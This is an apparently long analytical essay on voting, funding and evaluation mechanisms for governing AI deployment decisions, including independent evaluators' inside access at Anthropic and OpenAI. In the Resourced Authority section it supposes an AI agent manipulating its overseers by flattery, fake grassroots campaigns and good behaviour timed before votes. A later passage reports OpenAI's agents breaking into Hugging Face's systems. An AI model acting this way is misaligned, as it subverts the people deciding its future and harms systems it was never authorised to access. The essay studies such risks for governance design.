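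A committee that approved new AI models several times a year could use storable votes. A government might let most releases pass and save its votes for a model that threatened its power grid. But Casella's voting model assumes that a member's preferences at one meeting are independent of its preferences at the next. A country with fragile infrastructure may strongly oppose nearly every release, and storable votes give no extra weight to a party that always cares a great deal. The most dangerous AI model might also arrive before cautious governments have saved enough votes to stop it.

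### Rationing strong claims

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, took Casella's idea further and showed that, with enough decisions, a group can come as close as it likes to the efficient result. They begin with two people who face a yes-or-no choice. Each person values "yes" over "no" at −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. An official who asked for these values would not learn how strongly each person cared, because everyone would claim to care strongly. The best the official can do is hold a vote and toss a coin if the two disagree. The person who cares less therefore gets their way in one decision in eight.

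Now suppose the same two people face 40 such decisions. The official requires each of them to report −2, −1, 1 and 2 exactly ten times each, and then treats the reports as true. A person who reports 2 on an issue worth 1 has to report 1 on an issue worth 2, and so risks losing the decision that matters more to them. The best strategy is to be as truthful as the quotas allow. Some false reports are unavoidable, since a person might feel strongly about 12 of the issues in one direction, but their share becomes negligible as the number of decisions grows.

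The general theorem covers any number of people and any rule that is Pareto efficient on average. An approximately truthful equilibrium exists, its decisions approach the intended ones, and a person who is as truthful as possible gets close to the intended benefit whatever the others do. Groups that coordinate their reports can gain almost nothing in the limit. The result doesn't require payments or comparisons between different people's benefits. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, later found that the definition of approximate truthfulness was slightly too strict, but the theorem holds once that definition is relaxed.

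The method also helps with the piano sale, where both sides misstate their values to get a better price. If Erika and Peter had many pianos to trade and had to report each possible value a fixed number of times, nearly all the worthwhile sales would go through.

For AI, the quotas are the main difficulty. The official has to know in advance how often each party has a strong preference. A quota that is too low forces a vulnerable country to describe a serious threat as a minor one. The decisions also have to be numerous, similar in importance and independent of one another. Routine updates to a model that a city uses might qualify, but a single decision to publish the weights of a dangerous model would not. The theorem also assumes private values, meaning that one party's information doesn't affect what the others want. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that without this assumption, a nearly truthful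 equilibrium still exists, but there may be others in which the parties are far from truthful.

### An experiment on AI behaviour

Few studies have tried quadratic voting on a question about AI. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) used Inclusive.AI, a platform they built with funding from OpenAI, to ask 114 people in the United States how a chatbot should interpret political videos. Participants saw GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They discussed it with a chatbot and then with one another, and had 48 hours to vote on four options for future models.

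Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Two groups used quadratic voting, where four tokens counted as two votes, and two used weighted voting, where each token counted as one vote. Under each voting method, everyone in one group received the same number of tokens, while in the other group 20% of the participants received 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. The table shows the average share of tokens that participants gave to each option.

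| Option | Quadratic, equal tokens | Quadratic, unequal | Weighted, equal tokens | Weighted, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide more specific facts | 43% | 33% | 39% | 40% |
| Analyse speakers' emotions | 26% | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| Add a way for users to give feedback | 15% | 22% | 19% | 19% |
| Keep the current model | 8% | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| Number of participants | 29 | 30 | 27 | 28 |

The four options came out in the same order in every group. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the voting method significantly influences outcomes, but chance could easily produce differences this large in these shares in groups of about 30.

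The evidence is better on how people felt about the process. On a five-point scale, participants' worry about unexpected results was 0.48 points lower under quadratic voting and 0.40 points lower with equal tokens. Equal tokens also made the process seem more politically equal. But overall satisfaction was high in all four groups, and it was highest, averaging 4.17, in the group that used quadratic voting with unequal tokens. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the result.

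The experiment is therefore evidence that people will accept quadratic voting, but it can't show whether the method finds the option with the greatest total benefit. Nobody knew how much each participant gained from each option, and participants had no reason to save their tokens, which had no other use. They were also choosing how a chatbot should behave, where a mistake would do them little harm.

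### Contributions that release computing power

*Resourced Authority*, the proposal by Praphul Chandra, Sujit Gujar and Ganesh Ghalme to tie an AI agent's computing power to its support among stakeholders, is a much more complete design. Its formula for counting support comes from quadratic funding, a way of paying for public goods. As *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) explains, the organiser takes the square root of each person's contribution to a project, adds up the roots and squares the sum:

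(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

If five people give 4 each, the project gets (5 × 2)² = 100, with 20 from the contributors and 80 from a matching fund. If one person gives 20, the project gets only 20. Gitcoin, a platform that funds software for the Ethereum blockchain, distributes money this way.

Chandra and colleagues use the formula to measure support, applying it separately to contributions for and against running the agent. In their example, five supporters give 4 each and one objector gives 36. The supporters count as 100 and the objector as 36, so net support is 64, even though the objector gave more money than all the supporters together.

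The agent may run only if it meets three conditions. An independent body must have certified that it is safe within set limits. Support must reach a quorum, so that a few enthusiasts cannot approve an agent that nobody else has noticed. Net support must also exceed a minimum margin, which is higher for starting an agent than for letting it continue.

Suppose the quorum is 50, the margin for starting is 40 and the margin for continuing is 20. The agent in the example can start. If a second objector then gives 4, the opposition rises from 36 to (6 + 2)² = 64 and net support falls from 64 to 36. The agent may continue if it is already running, but it could not start at that level. The gap between the two margins prevents small changes in opinion from switching the agent on and off.

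Net support then determines how much computing power the agent gets, up to the safety ceiling set by the independent body. The decision takes the form of a signed licence, which the agent's chips verify directly. When the licence expires or the agent has used up its allowance, the chips stop running it, and the stakeholders decide again.

Contributions are in a separate currency that only verified people can hold, so the agent can't pay for its own approval. If the agent is approved, the contributions pay for running and overseeing it. If not, contributors get their money back, plus a bonus for committing early. The company that deploys the agent also posts a bond. If an audit or a court-like process confirms that the agent caused harm, the company forfeits the bond to the objectors who were harmed. In return, its liability is capped at the bond as long as it stays within the approved limits.

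### What the design achieves

The strongest proof in *Resourced Authority* shows that someone the agent would harm never gains by contributing in its favour, and that someone it would benefit never gains by contributing against it. The second result assumes that the contribution and the refund bonus together are worth no more than the benefit. Otherwise, a supporter might prefer to collect the bonus for a failed proposal. The proof also assumes that only people who were actually harmed receive compensation, and that the amount doesn't depend on what they contributed.

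A further proof shows that people do best by contributing as soon as they arrive, as long as others don't react to the timing. But contributions are public, so others could react. Making contributions public also conflicts with the advice to keep quadratic votes secret, and the bonus for early contributions only partly makes up for the lack of secrecy.

The main theorem is that the agent runs exactly when the formula, applied to people's true stakes, gives enough support. It assumes that everyone knows everyone else's stakes and that people are willing to contribute up to the full amount they stand to gain or lose, a property Chandra and colleagues take from earlier work on crowdfunding. They expect the same result when stakes are private but don't develop the argument. The design is therefore not strategy-proof. It gives people good reasons to pick the right side, but the theorem doesn't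 show that they will reveal how much they care when others don't already know.

Even with honest contributions, the agent can run when the total harm exceeds the total benefit. In the example, the supporters gain a total of 20 and the objector loses 36. Chandra and colleagues present this as an intended feature, because it stops a rich minority from overruling a broad majority.

Quadratic voting would have rejected the agent if votes were proportional to stakes. A quadratic voter with twice the stake buys twice the votes and pays four times as much, so the square root of the payment is proportional to the stake. Chandra and colleagues' theorem also involves squares and square roots, but there the contribution itself is proportional to the stake. Taking its square root shrinks large stakes, so a person with four times the stake counts only twice as much before the final squaring.

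In the five-party vote on going from 4 to 5, this formula gives the supporters 17.8 and the opponents 17.3, so a starting margin of even 0.5 would keep the level at 4. The distortion is much greater when a capability helps many people slightly and harms a few severely. If 100 people gain 1 each and one hospital loses 1,000, the formula gives 10,000 for support and 1,000 for opposition. It gives the hospital's large contribution relatively little weight, as if it reflected wealth, but the hospital may be contributing that much out of desperation.

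### Where the design stops working

Chandra and colleagues limit their proposal to agents that affect a definable community, do only reversible harm, and do more when they have more computing power. There must also be real disagreement about the agent, and an outsider must be able to tell afterwards whether it caused harm. They consider an agent that manages a city's power grid a good fit, but rule out weapons and general-purpose chatbots. They consider a market inappropriate for catastrophic or irreversible harm and leave those decisions to the body that sets the safety ceiling.

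Most shared capabilities fail at least one of these tests. A model that finds flaws in widely used software affects people everywhere, so nobody can list everyone affected. An attack that exploits such a flaw in a hospital's systems can also do permanent harm. The design could still govern narrower uses, such as how much computing power a group of hospitals gives the model to search their own systems for flaws.

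The formula also makes verified identities essential. If the objector who gave 36 could pose as nine people giving 4 each, the opposition would rise from 36 to 324 for the same money. Chandra and colleagues assume that somebody else has solved this problem. They also depend on whoever holds the key that signs the licences, since that person or body can override the result. Chips can record which model ran and how much computing power it used, but people still have to judge whether it did harm.

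The problem they consider deepest is that an agent may influence the people who decide its future. Unlike a publicly funded bridge, an AI agent can flatter its users, organise false grassroots campaigns, or behave especially well before a vote. Giving more weight to the number of contributors than to the amount they give makes this easier. If the agent in the example persuaded ten bystanders to give 1 each, contributions in its favour would rise only from 20 to 30, but its measured support would rise from 100 to 400.

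Chandra and colleagues suggest basing compensation on verified outcomes instead of opinions, and separating the people who operate an agent from those who govern it. They also want objections to trigger a pause and a review instead of an immediate shutdown, partly because the power to stop an agent is also open to manipulation. These measures make manipulation harder but don't prevent it. A full solution would guarantee that the decision doesn't change if the agent shifts people's preferences by no more than a set amount, and nobody has yet designed a mechanism that does this.

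## Pooling what the parties know about the danger

When all the parties want the same thing and differ only in what they know, a good procedure has to combine their evidence. Measuring how strongly each party feels doesn't help. For example, the five parties might all want to deploy a certain model if it is safe and hold it back if it is dangerous, but each has run its own tests and none can be sure whether it is safe.

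### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a vote does this well. In his model, one of two options is correct, and each voter picks it with probability p. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half (Schoenebeck and Tao, 2021, *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*). If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 2%.

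The theorem holds when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong (competence) and when, given the truth, one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely (independence).

The assumption that each party is competent can fail with a new capability. If every party's tests miss a certain kind of danger, each party will usually be wrong about models that have it, and asking more parties makes a wrong approval more likely.

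### How many approvals to require

If each of the five parties judges correctly 84% of the time, as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the number of approvals required determines how often the group makes each kind of mistake.

| Approvals required | Bad deployment goes ahead | Good deployment is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three of five | 3% | 3% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 18% |
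| Five of five | 0.01% | 58% |

The choice between requiring three approvals and requiring four matters only when exactly three parties approve, since the two rules agree in all other cases. The two refusals then cancel two of the approvals. If good and bad deployments were equally likely at the start, the remaining approval makes a good one 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 times as likely as a bad one. Going ahead is therefore right unless a wrong deployment does more than 5.25 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. With four approvals and one refusal, three approvals remain, and the ratio is 5.25³, or about 145. Unanimity is worth requiring only if a wrong deployment does more than about 145 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

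The starting odds that a proposal is bad matter as much as the losses from a wrong decision. If only one proposal in ten is bad, the ratio for choosing four over three rises from 5.25 to about 47.

An official who sets a voting threshold has to know whether the parties disagree because their interests differ or because they judge the danger differently. If their interests differ and too much deployment is three times as bad as too little, Weitzman's rule requires four of the five parties to agree to an increase. But if the five share a goal and a wrong deployment is three times as bad as a wrong refusal, three approvals are enough.

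### When honest votes are irrational

So far each party has voted as its own tests suggest. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks pointed out in 1996 that this can be irrational, even when all the voters want the correct result.

A vote matters only when it changes the outcome. Suppose five parties must agree unanimously to deploy a model, a wrong deployment is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal, and one party's tests look alarming. Its refusal makes a difference only if the other four approve. If those four vote as their own tests indicate, their four favourable results and its one alarming result together make the model 145 times as likely to be good as bad. Those odds are better than ten to one, so the party should ignore its own tests and approve.

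If everyone reasoned this way, approval would mean nothing, so in equilibrium parties with alarming results approve only 19% of the time, while those with favourable results always approve. Bad deployments then go ahead 0.36% of the time, compared with 0.01% if everyone were honest, and the group still blocks half of the good ones. Requiring only four approvals lets 0.29% of bad deployments through and blocks 18% of good ones. It also makes honesty rational, because a party with an alarming result now changes the outcome only when there are three favourable results to two alarming ones, which isn't enough to justify the risk of deploying.

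Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 1998 that this weakness of unanimity persists in large groups. If approval requires any fixed fraction of votes short of unanimity, the probability of a mistake falls to zero as the group grows, but under unanimity it doesn't. With the costs and accuracy used here, a very large group that required unanimity would approve about 0.75% of bad deployments, more than the group of five, and block 61% of good ones.

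*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the argument on groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants did vote for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups' decisions didn't match the theory, and wrong convictions were rarer under unanimity than under majority rule. The danger of unanimity may therefore be smaller in practice than in theory, though it still blocks good decisions.

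A more basic reply is that real committees talk before they vote. If the five parties share a goal and reveal their test results, they all know how many were favourable. With a cost ratio of ten, they will all want to deploy if at least four results were favourable, so they will all vote the same way. The voting rule then makes no difference, and even a unanimity rule produces the same error rates as the four-of-five rule.

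This reply works only if the parties agree on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on the goal. Suppose one of five parties thinks a wrong deployment is only three times as bad as wrongly holding back, while the other four think it is ten times as bad. The first party would deploy with three favourable results, but the others want four. If its own result is alarming, it gains by reporting it as favourable, because the lie changes the decision only when exactly three of the others had favourable results, and in that case it wants to deploy. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen says that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

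### Experts who are keener than the regulator

A regulator may have to rely on experts who are known to favour deployment. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (Kattwinkel and Winter, 2026) finds that the regulator's best rule without payments is, strangely, to approve only if neither too few nor too many experts vote yes.

In their example, nine experts each have a test that is right two thirds of the time. The experts would approve after three favourable results and the regulator only after five. This could happen if the regulator considers wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally bad, while the experts consider a wrong refusal 16 times as bad as a wrong approval. If the regulator simply required five yes votes, an expert with an unfavourable result would vote yes anyway, because that vote matters only when exactly four others had favourable results, which is more than the three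 the expert needs to favour approval.

Approving with four to eight votes and refusing with nine solves this problem. An expert who lies about an unfavourable result may raise the count from three to four and win approval, but may also raise it from eight to nine and block a model that is almost certainly good. Given the losses assumed for each error, the second risk slightly outweighs the chance of winning approval. If good and bad models are equally common, the rule approves 35% of bad ones, compared with 62% under the rule the experts would choose, and blocks 7% of good ones instead of 1%.

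Under a similar rule in the Talmud, a court that voted unanimously to convict in a capital case had to acquit the defendant. *When Consensus Acquits* gives a different reason for the rule. A captured court and an honest one are hardest to tell apart when they vote unanimously, so if someone may have captured the court, a verdict with a little dissent is more trustworthy. Either argument would be hard to apply, because a regulator would have to commit to refusing a model that every expert recommended, and then keep that commitment. But both weaken the common assumption that a unanimous panel is the best evidence a regulator can get.

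### When the parties make the same mistakes

Independence is the condition most likely to fail for AI. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how badly it fails when the voters are language models. They had 28 models check four kinds of items whose correctness was known: factual claims to be judged against evidence, solutions to maths problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model approved or rejected each of the 1,557 items four times, producing 174,384 votes.

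Li and Hai represent each voter's judgment as a score with a shared and an individual part,

√ρ·W + √(1 − ρ)·ε.

W is the same for every voter, while ε varies by voter. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A voter approves if its score falls below a cut-off. The correlation ρ is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if all voters always agree. For pairs of openly downloadable models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on those that didn't. Repeated answers from a single model had a median correlation of 1.00, so taking the majority of three such answers hardly helped.

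With any positive correlation, a larger group no longer becomes infallible. If each voter is right with probability p, even an unlimited number of voters is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With p at 84% and ρ at 0.6, this is 10%. A single voter is wrong 16% of the time, so an infinite panel would remove less than half of the error.

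Applying the same correlation to the five parties changes the earlier table considerably.

| Approvals required | Bad goes ahead, independent errors | Bad goes ahead, correlation 0.6 | Good is blocked, independent errors | Good is blocked, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 3% | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 6% | 18% | 21% |
| Five of five | 0.01% | 2.4% | 58% | 38% |

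The approvals now partly repeat one another, so a narrow majority is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Requiring four approvals out of five becomes better than requiring three once a wrong deployment is 1.6 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, compared with 5.25 times for independent approvals. Requiring all five becomes worthwhile at a ratio of about 4.5, compared with 145. Even unanimous approval makes the model only 26 times as likely to be good as bad, while five independent approvals would make it about 4,000 times as likely. If a wrong deployment is more than 26 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, this panel's approval should never be enough by itself.

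Li and Hai tested whether such calculations help on real votes. They estimated accuracy and correlation from half of the items, chose thresholds for several cost ratios, and measured losses on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold to suit the costs, but assuming independent errors, reduced it to 52.50. Accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77 and changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering the costs, which doesn't require estimating correlations. However, all the items came from standard benchmarks, and models' errors might be more or less correlated on questions about danger.

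Human experts who read the same evaluations have a similar problem. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a fundamental tension between competence and independence. A good test makes everyone who reads it more accurate, but when the test is wrong, it makes them all wrong together. If five governments base their votes entirely on one laboratory's report, the five votes reflect only one piece of evidence. A second test by a different method would add more than a sixth government would. An official should therefore ask each party what its judgment is based on, and count the sources instead of the votes.

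### Scoring forecasts

Yes-or-no votes also don't record how sure each party is. An official can ask for probabilities instead and reward accuracy. Suppose a party reports a probability r that a deployment will cause serious harm within a year. At the end of the year, its penalty is (r − x)², where x is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it didn't. If the party believes the probability is 30%, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 30% and 0.25 if it reports 10%. The expected penalty is always lowest when r equals the probability the party believes.

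That changes if the party also gains from a low report. Suppose a developer expects to earn an extra $1 million for every percentage point it takes off the reported risk. To keep it from understating the risk by more than one point, the official would have to scale up the penalty until the largest possible fine was $5 billion. The fine has to be this large because a small lie costs the developer very little under this formula.

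Scoring also needs an outcome, and if the group refuses to deploy, nobody will find out what would have happened. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, add that payments are impossible when the event is far in the future or a bad decision could be catastrophic. They studied how to pool forecasts without payments. Their experts give probabilities for a range of outcomes from mild to severe, and the official cares about the probability that the outcome will cross some threshold of severity.

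One of their solutions is to take, for each possible threshold, the median of the experts' probabilities. As with votes on a level, no expert can then gain by exaggerating. This holds for every threshold at once, even if nobody knows in advance which one will matter.

Taking the median of experts' estimates doesn't combine their evidence. Suppose five experts start with a risk estimate of 10%, and each makes a separate discovery that raises their own estimate to 30%. The median is then 30%, but if the discoveries are independent, someone who knew all five should put the risk at 99%. Experts therefore need to share their discoveries as well as their estimates.

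### Checking reports against other reports

Peer prediction can reward honesty when no outcome will ever be observed. The official scores each report by how well it predicts what another party reports. In the running example, a party whose test raises an alarm should expect a 73% chance that another party's test raises one too. If its own test was clean, the chance is 27%. The official turns each report into the matching forecast and applies the same squared penalty. If the others are honest, a party with an alarm then expects to lose 0.20 by reporting it and 0.41 by hiding it.

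Honest reporting is one equilibrium, but another is for all five parties to report a clean test whatever they found, in which case each loses only 0.07. Schoenebeck and Tao mention many later designs with stronger guarantees, but note that all rely on payments. A party that gains enough from the deployment itself would still accept the penalty.

The psychologist Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a related method in which people give their own answer and predict everyone else's. The group then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than predicted. This can identify the right answer even when only a minority with specialised knowledge gives it. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and a large panel's tests raise an alarm 40% of the time if a model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. Most tests come out clean either way, so a majority vote always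 favours deployment. But alarms will be more common than predicted only if the model is dangerous. In that case the panel will on average predict 19% alarms and see 40%, whereas with a safe model it will predict 15% and see 10%.

Prelec's method assumes that people don't care which answer wins. Schoenebeck and Tao allow for preferences as well as evidence. Some of their voters always want to accept a proposal, some always want to reject it, and the rest would decide according to the facts if they knew them. In a vote on releasing an AI model, 30% might always favour release, 25% might always oppose it, and 45% might favour it only if the model is safe. If everyone knew the facts, 75% would support releasing a safe model and 70% would oppose releasing a dangerous one.

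Schoenebeck and Tao's mechanism uses no payments. It asks voters for their preferences and for predictions of what others will say, and aims to choose what the majority would want if it knew the truth. Honest answers form an equilibrium in which no group of voters can do better by lying together, for the same reason that groups can't manipulate the median. The guarantee strengthens as the number of voters grows, but it requires everyone to know how many voters of each type there are. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that no mechanism can offer the same guarantee without this knowledge. A city council might have it, but governments facing a new capability probably don't, because each has a reason to present its fixed interests as an honest worry about the facts.

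### What a developer's choices reveal

Often the developer knows far more about the danger than the other parties, because it has run the tests, and also gains the most from deployment. A vote among the others cannot recover evidence that none of them holds, but the developer's willingness to risk money can reveal some of it.

Singh and colleagues propose licences based on this idea. Say a regulator wants only models that would pass a certain safety test more than 90% of the time. It charges a fee of $10 million and lets the developer earn up to $11.1 million if the model passes and nothing if it fails. A developer whose model passes 85% of the time expects to earn about $9.4 million, less than the fee, and declines. One whose model passes 95% of the time expects $10.5 million and accepts. When a developer accepts, the regulator learns that the developer believes its model is good enough,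 without seeing the model's weights or training data.

Singh and colleagues prove that suitable terms exist only if the failing models form a closed, convex set, so any random mixture of failing models must also fail. A single pass mark meets this condition, but a checklist usually doesn't. Suppose the regulator requires a pass rate above 90% on each of two tests. One model always passes the first test and passes the second 85% of the time, and another does the reverse. Both models fail, but a developer that switches between them at random passes each test 92.5% of the time. Any terms based on test results that exclude this developer also exclude an honest one whose single model passes each test 92.5% of the time.

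Two further limits matter more for dangerous capabilities. Acceptance shows only what the developer believes, so an overconfident developer will accept terms it shouldn't. And the licence works through sales, but a company can also profit from a model it never sells. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models were behind much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Outsiders need access inside the company to learn about such models.

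### Evaluators with inside access

In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on evidence readers couldn't see.

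Evidence of danger also reveals capability, and an arrangement like this eases that problem by giving the public a conclusion while keeping the details from rivals. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. Since the company has these reasons to redact whatever the findings, readers can't treat a redaction as a sign of bad news.

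Inside access also lets an evaluator compare what a company publishes with what it knows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one such comparison. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. The public wording was accurate but didn't show how close the estimate was to two. METR, which calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

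METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Although METR needs companies to invite it back, these disagreements are some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

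OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics said the agreements fell well short of that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to staff. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

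The rules on publication are better designed than the rules on access. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

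Time is another constraint. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers' judgment. If outside evaluators and developers rely on similar models to analyze the evidence, they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

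The four assessors in OpenAI's programme answer different questions, so the programme lacks the protection a jury gets from having several people judge the same question. Apollo asks whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR examines misbehaviour in one large training run, Transluce reviews the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire mainly helps the company's own researchers look inside its models. If one of them makes a mistake, none of the others is in a position to notice. To get the benefit of several judgments, OpenAI would have to let at least two assessors examine the same claim, using evidence each had chosen itself.

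## Raising the level in steps

In the procedures described so far, the parties choose a level using what they know at the time. If they instead raise the level in small steps, each step can produce new evidence. They then have to decide how fast to raise the level and how easily they can lower it again.

### How fast a single planner would go

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) begins with a planner who acts for everyone and decides when each sector of an economy switches from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The level is the share of sectors that have switched. If the new technology is harmful, the harm appears at a random time. The planner then switches the sectors back, but some are stuck. The paper gives secondary education as an example of a sector that may get stuck, because it may be impossible to remove language models even after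 they prove to harm learning.

In simplified notation, the planner should switch a sector when

yearly gain > m · r · s · L.

Here m is the probability that the technology is harmful, r is the yearly rate at which the harm would appear if the technology is harmful, s is the probability that the sector gets stuck, and L is the total loss if it gets stuck.

Suppose m is 20%, r is 10% and s is 50%. Their product is 1%, so the planner switches only those sectors where the loss from getting stuck would be less than 100 times the yearly gain. Each year without harm makes the planner more optimistic. After ten such years m is down to 8.4%, and the limit rises to about 240 times the yearly gain. After twenty years m is 3.3% and the limit is about 610. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up, and the sectors where the loss would be largest relative to the yearly gain switch last.

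Faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when misused, so L grows with the technology. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses few of them. When the potential damage is large, the best level of adoption falls towards zero as the technology's growth rate approaches the rate at which the planner discounts the future.

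Private firms move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. In the numerical example, a firm that bears a tenth of the loss would switch at once even if the loss to society from getting stuck were almost 1,000 times the yearly gain. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, since AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Taxes set separately for each sector can correct both mistakes. A government that can't set them can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

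### Whether waiting teaches anything

In this model, evidence arrives at the same speed regardless of how many sectors have switched. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn from real use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption because harm is discovered sooner and society can react to it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

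The numbers above show how much depends on this assumption. If a tenth of the sectors produce evidence a tenth as fast, ten years without harm lower m from 20% to only 18%, instead of to 8.4%, and with no deployment m does not fall.

Which assumption fits depends on the harm. A laboratory can test on a simulated network whether a model can break into computers, so it has little need to release the model first. But it can't simulate what ten years of AI tutoring does to children. A pilot has to be large enough to reveal harms of this second kind. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including at least one such case, and a trial with 30,000 has a 95% chance. No pilot would show some harms, such as mass unemployment, because they appear only at a high level of deployment.

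A regulator may not know how a developer learns about risk, and can't count on it to report honestly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, however the developer learns. The rule can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experimentation. Within the quota, the developer decides when to stop, and the rule distorts that decision as little as possible. If a developer keener than the regulator sees enough bad news to stop, the regulator would want to stop too. The quota stops a developer that would otherwise continue for too long. It works like a ceiling on the level, and the regulator can set it without obtaining the developer's private evidence.

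### When the group votes at every step

Unlike a single planner, a group that runs a trial can't be sure of using the results well, because the members who control the next vote may turn out to have different interests. In Bruno Strulovici's model of this problem, *Learning While Voting* (2010), a group repeatedly chooses between a safe option and a risky one that suits only some members, and members learn whether it suits them only while the group uses it. He found that the group experiments less than any member would if that member controlled all later decisions, and less than would be best for the group as a whole. It may even reject a risky option that is better on average than the safe one.

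Suppose three governments are running a trial of a shared capability and have so far learned nothing from it. After one more month of the trial, each will know whether it gains or loses from the capability. Each has an even chance of gaining, independent of the others. A government that gains is better off by 1 a month, and one that loses is worse off by 3 a month. Once they know, the governments will vote on whether to keep the capability for another ten months.

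The extra month costs each government 1 on average. What it gets in return depends on the voting rule that will apply afterwards.

| Votes needed to keep the capability | Expected result of the ten months, per government | Expected result including the trial month |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 0 | −1 |
| All three | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Under majority rule, each government has three chances in eight of gaining and keeping the capability, and one in eight of losing and being outvoted. Since losses are three times as large as gains, these possibilities cancel out on average. That makes the trial month itself a net loss, so all three vote to stop. If continuing after the trial requires unanimity, no government can be forced to accept a loss, and all three vote for the trial month. A government that could make the later decision alone would favor the trial even more, with an expected result of 4.

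Unanimity is sometimes the wrong rule. Suppose each government has a one in five chance of gaining 3 a month and otherwise loses 1, and only one month follows the trial. The danger now is that one government gains a great deal but the others shut the capability down. Each government expects to lose 0.02 under majority rule and 0.18 under unanimity, but to gain 0.11 if a single vote is enough to continue. Drexl and Kleiner's fraction, L/(L + G), gives the right rule in both examples. It is three quarters in the first, which requires all three votes, and one quarter in the second, which requires one.

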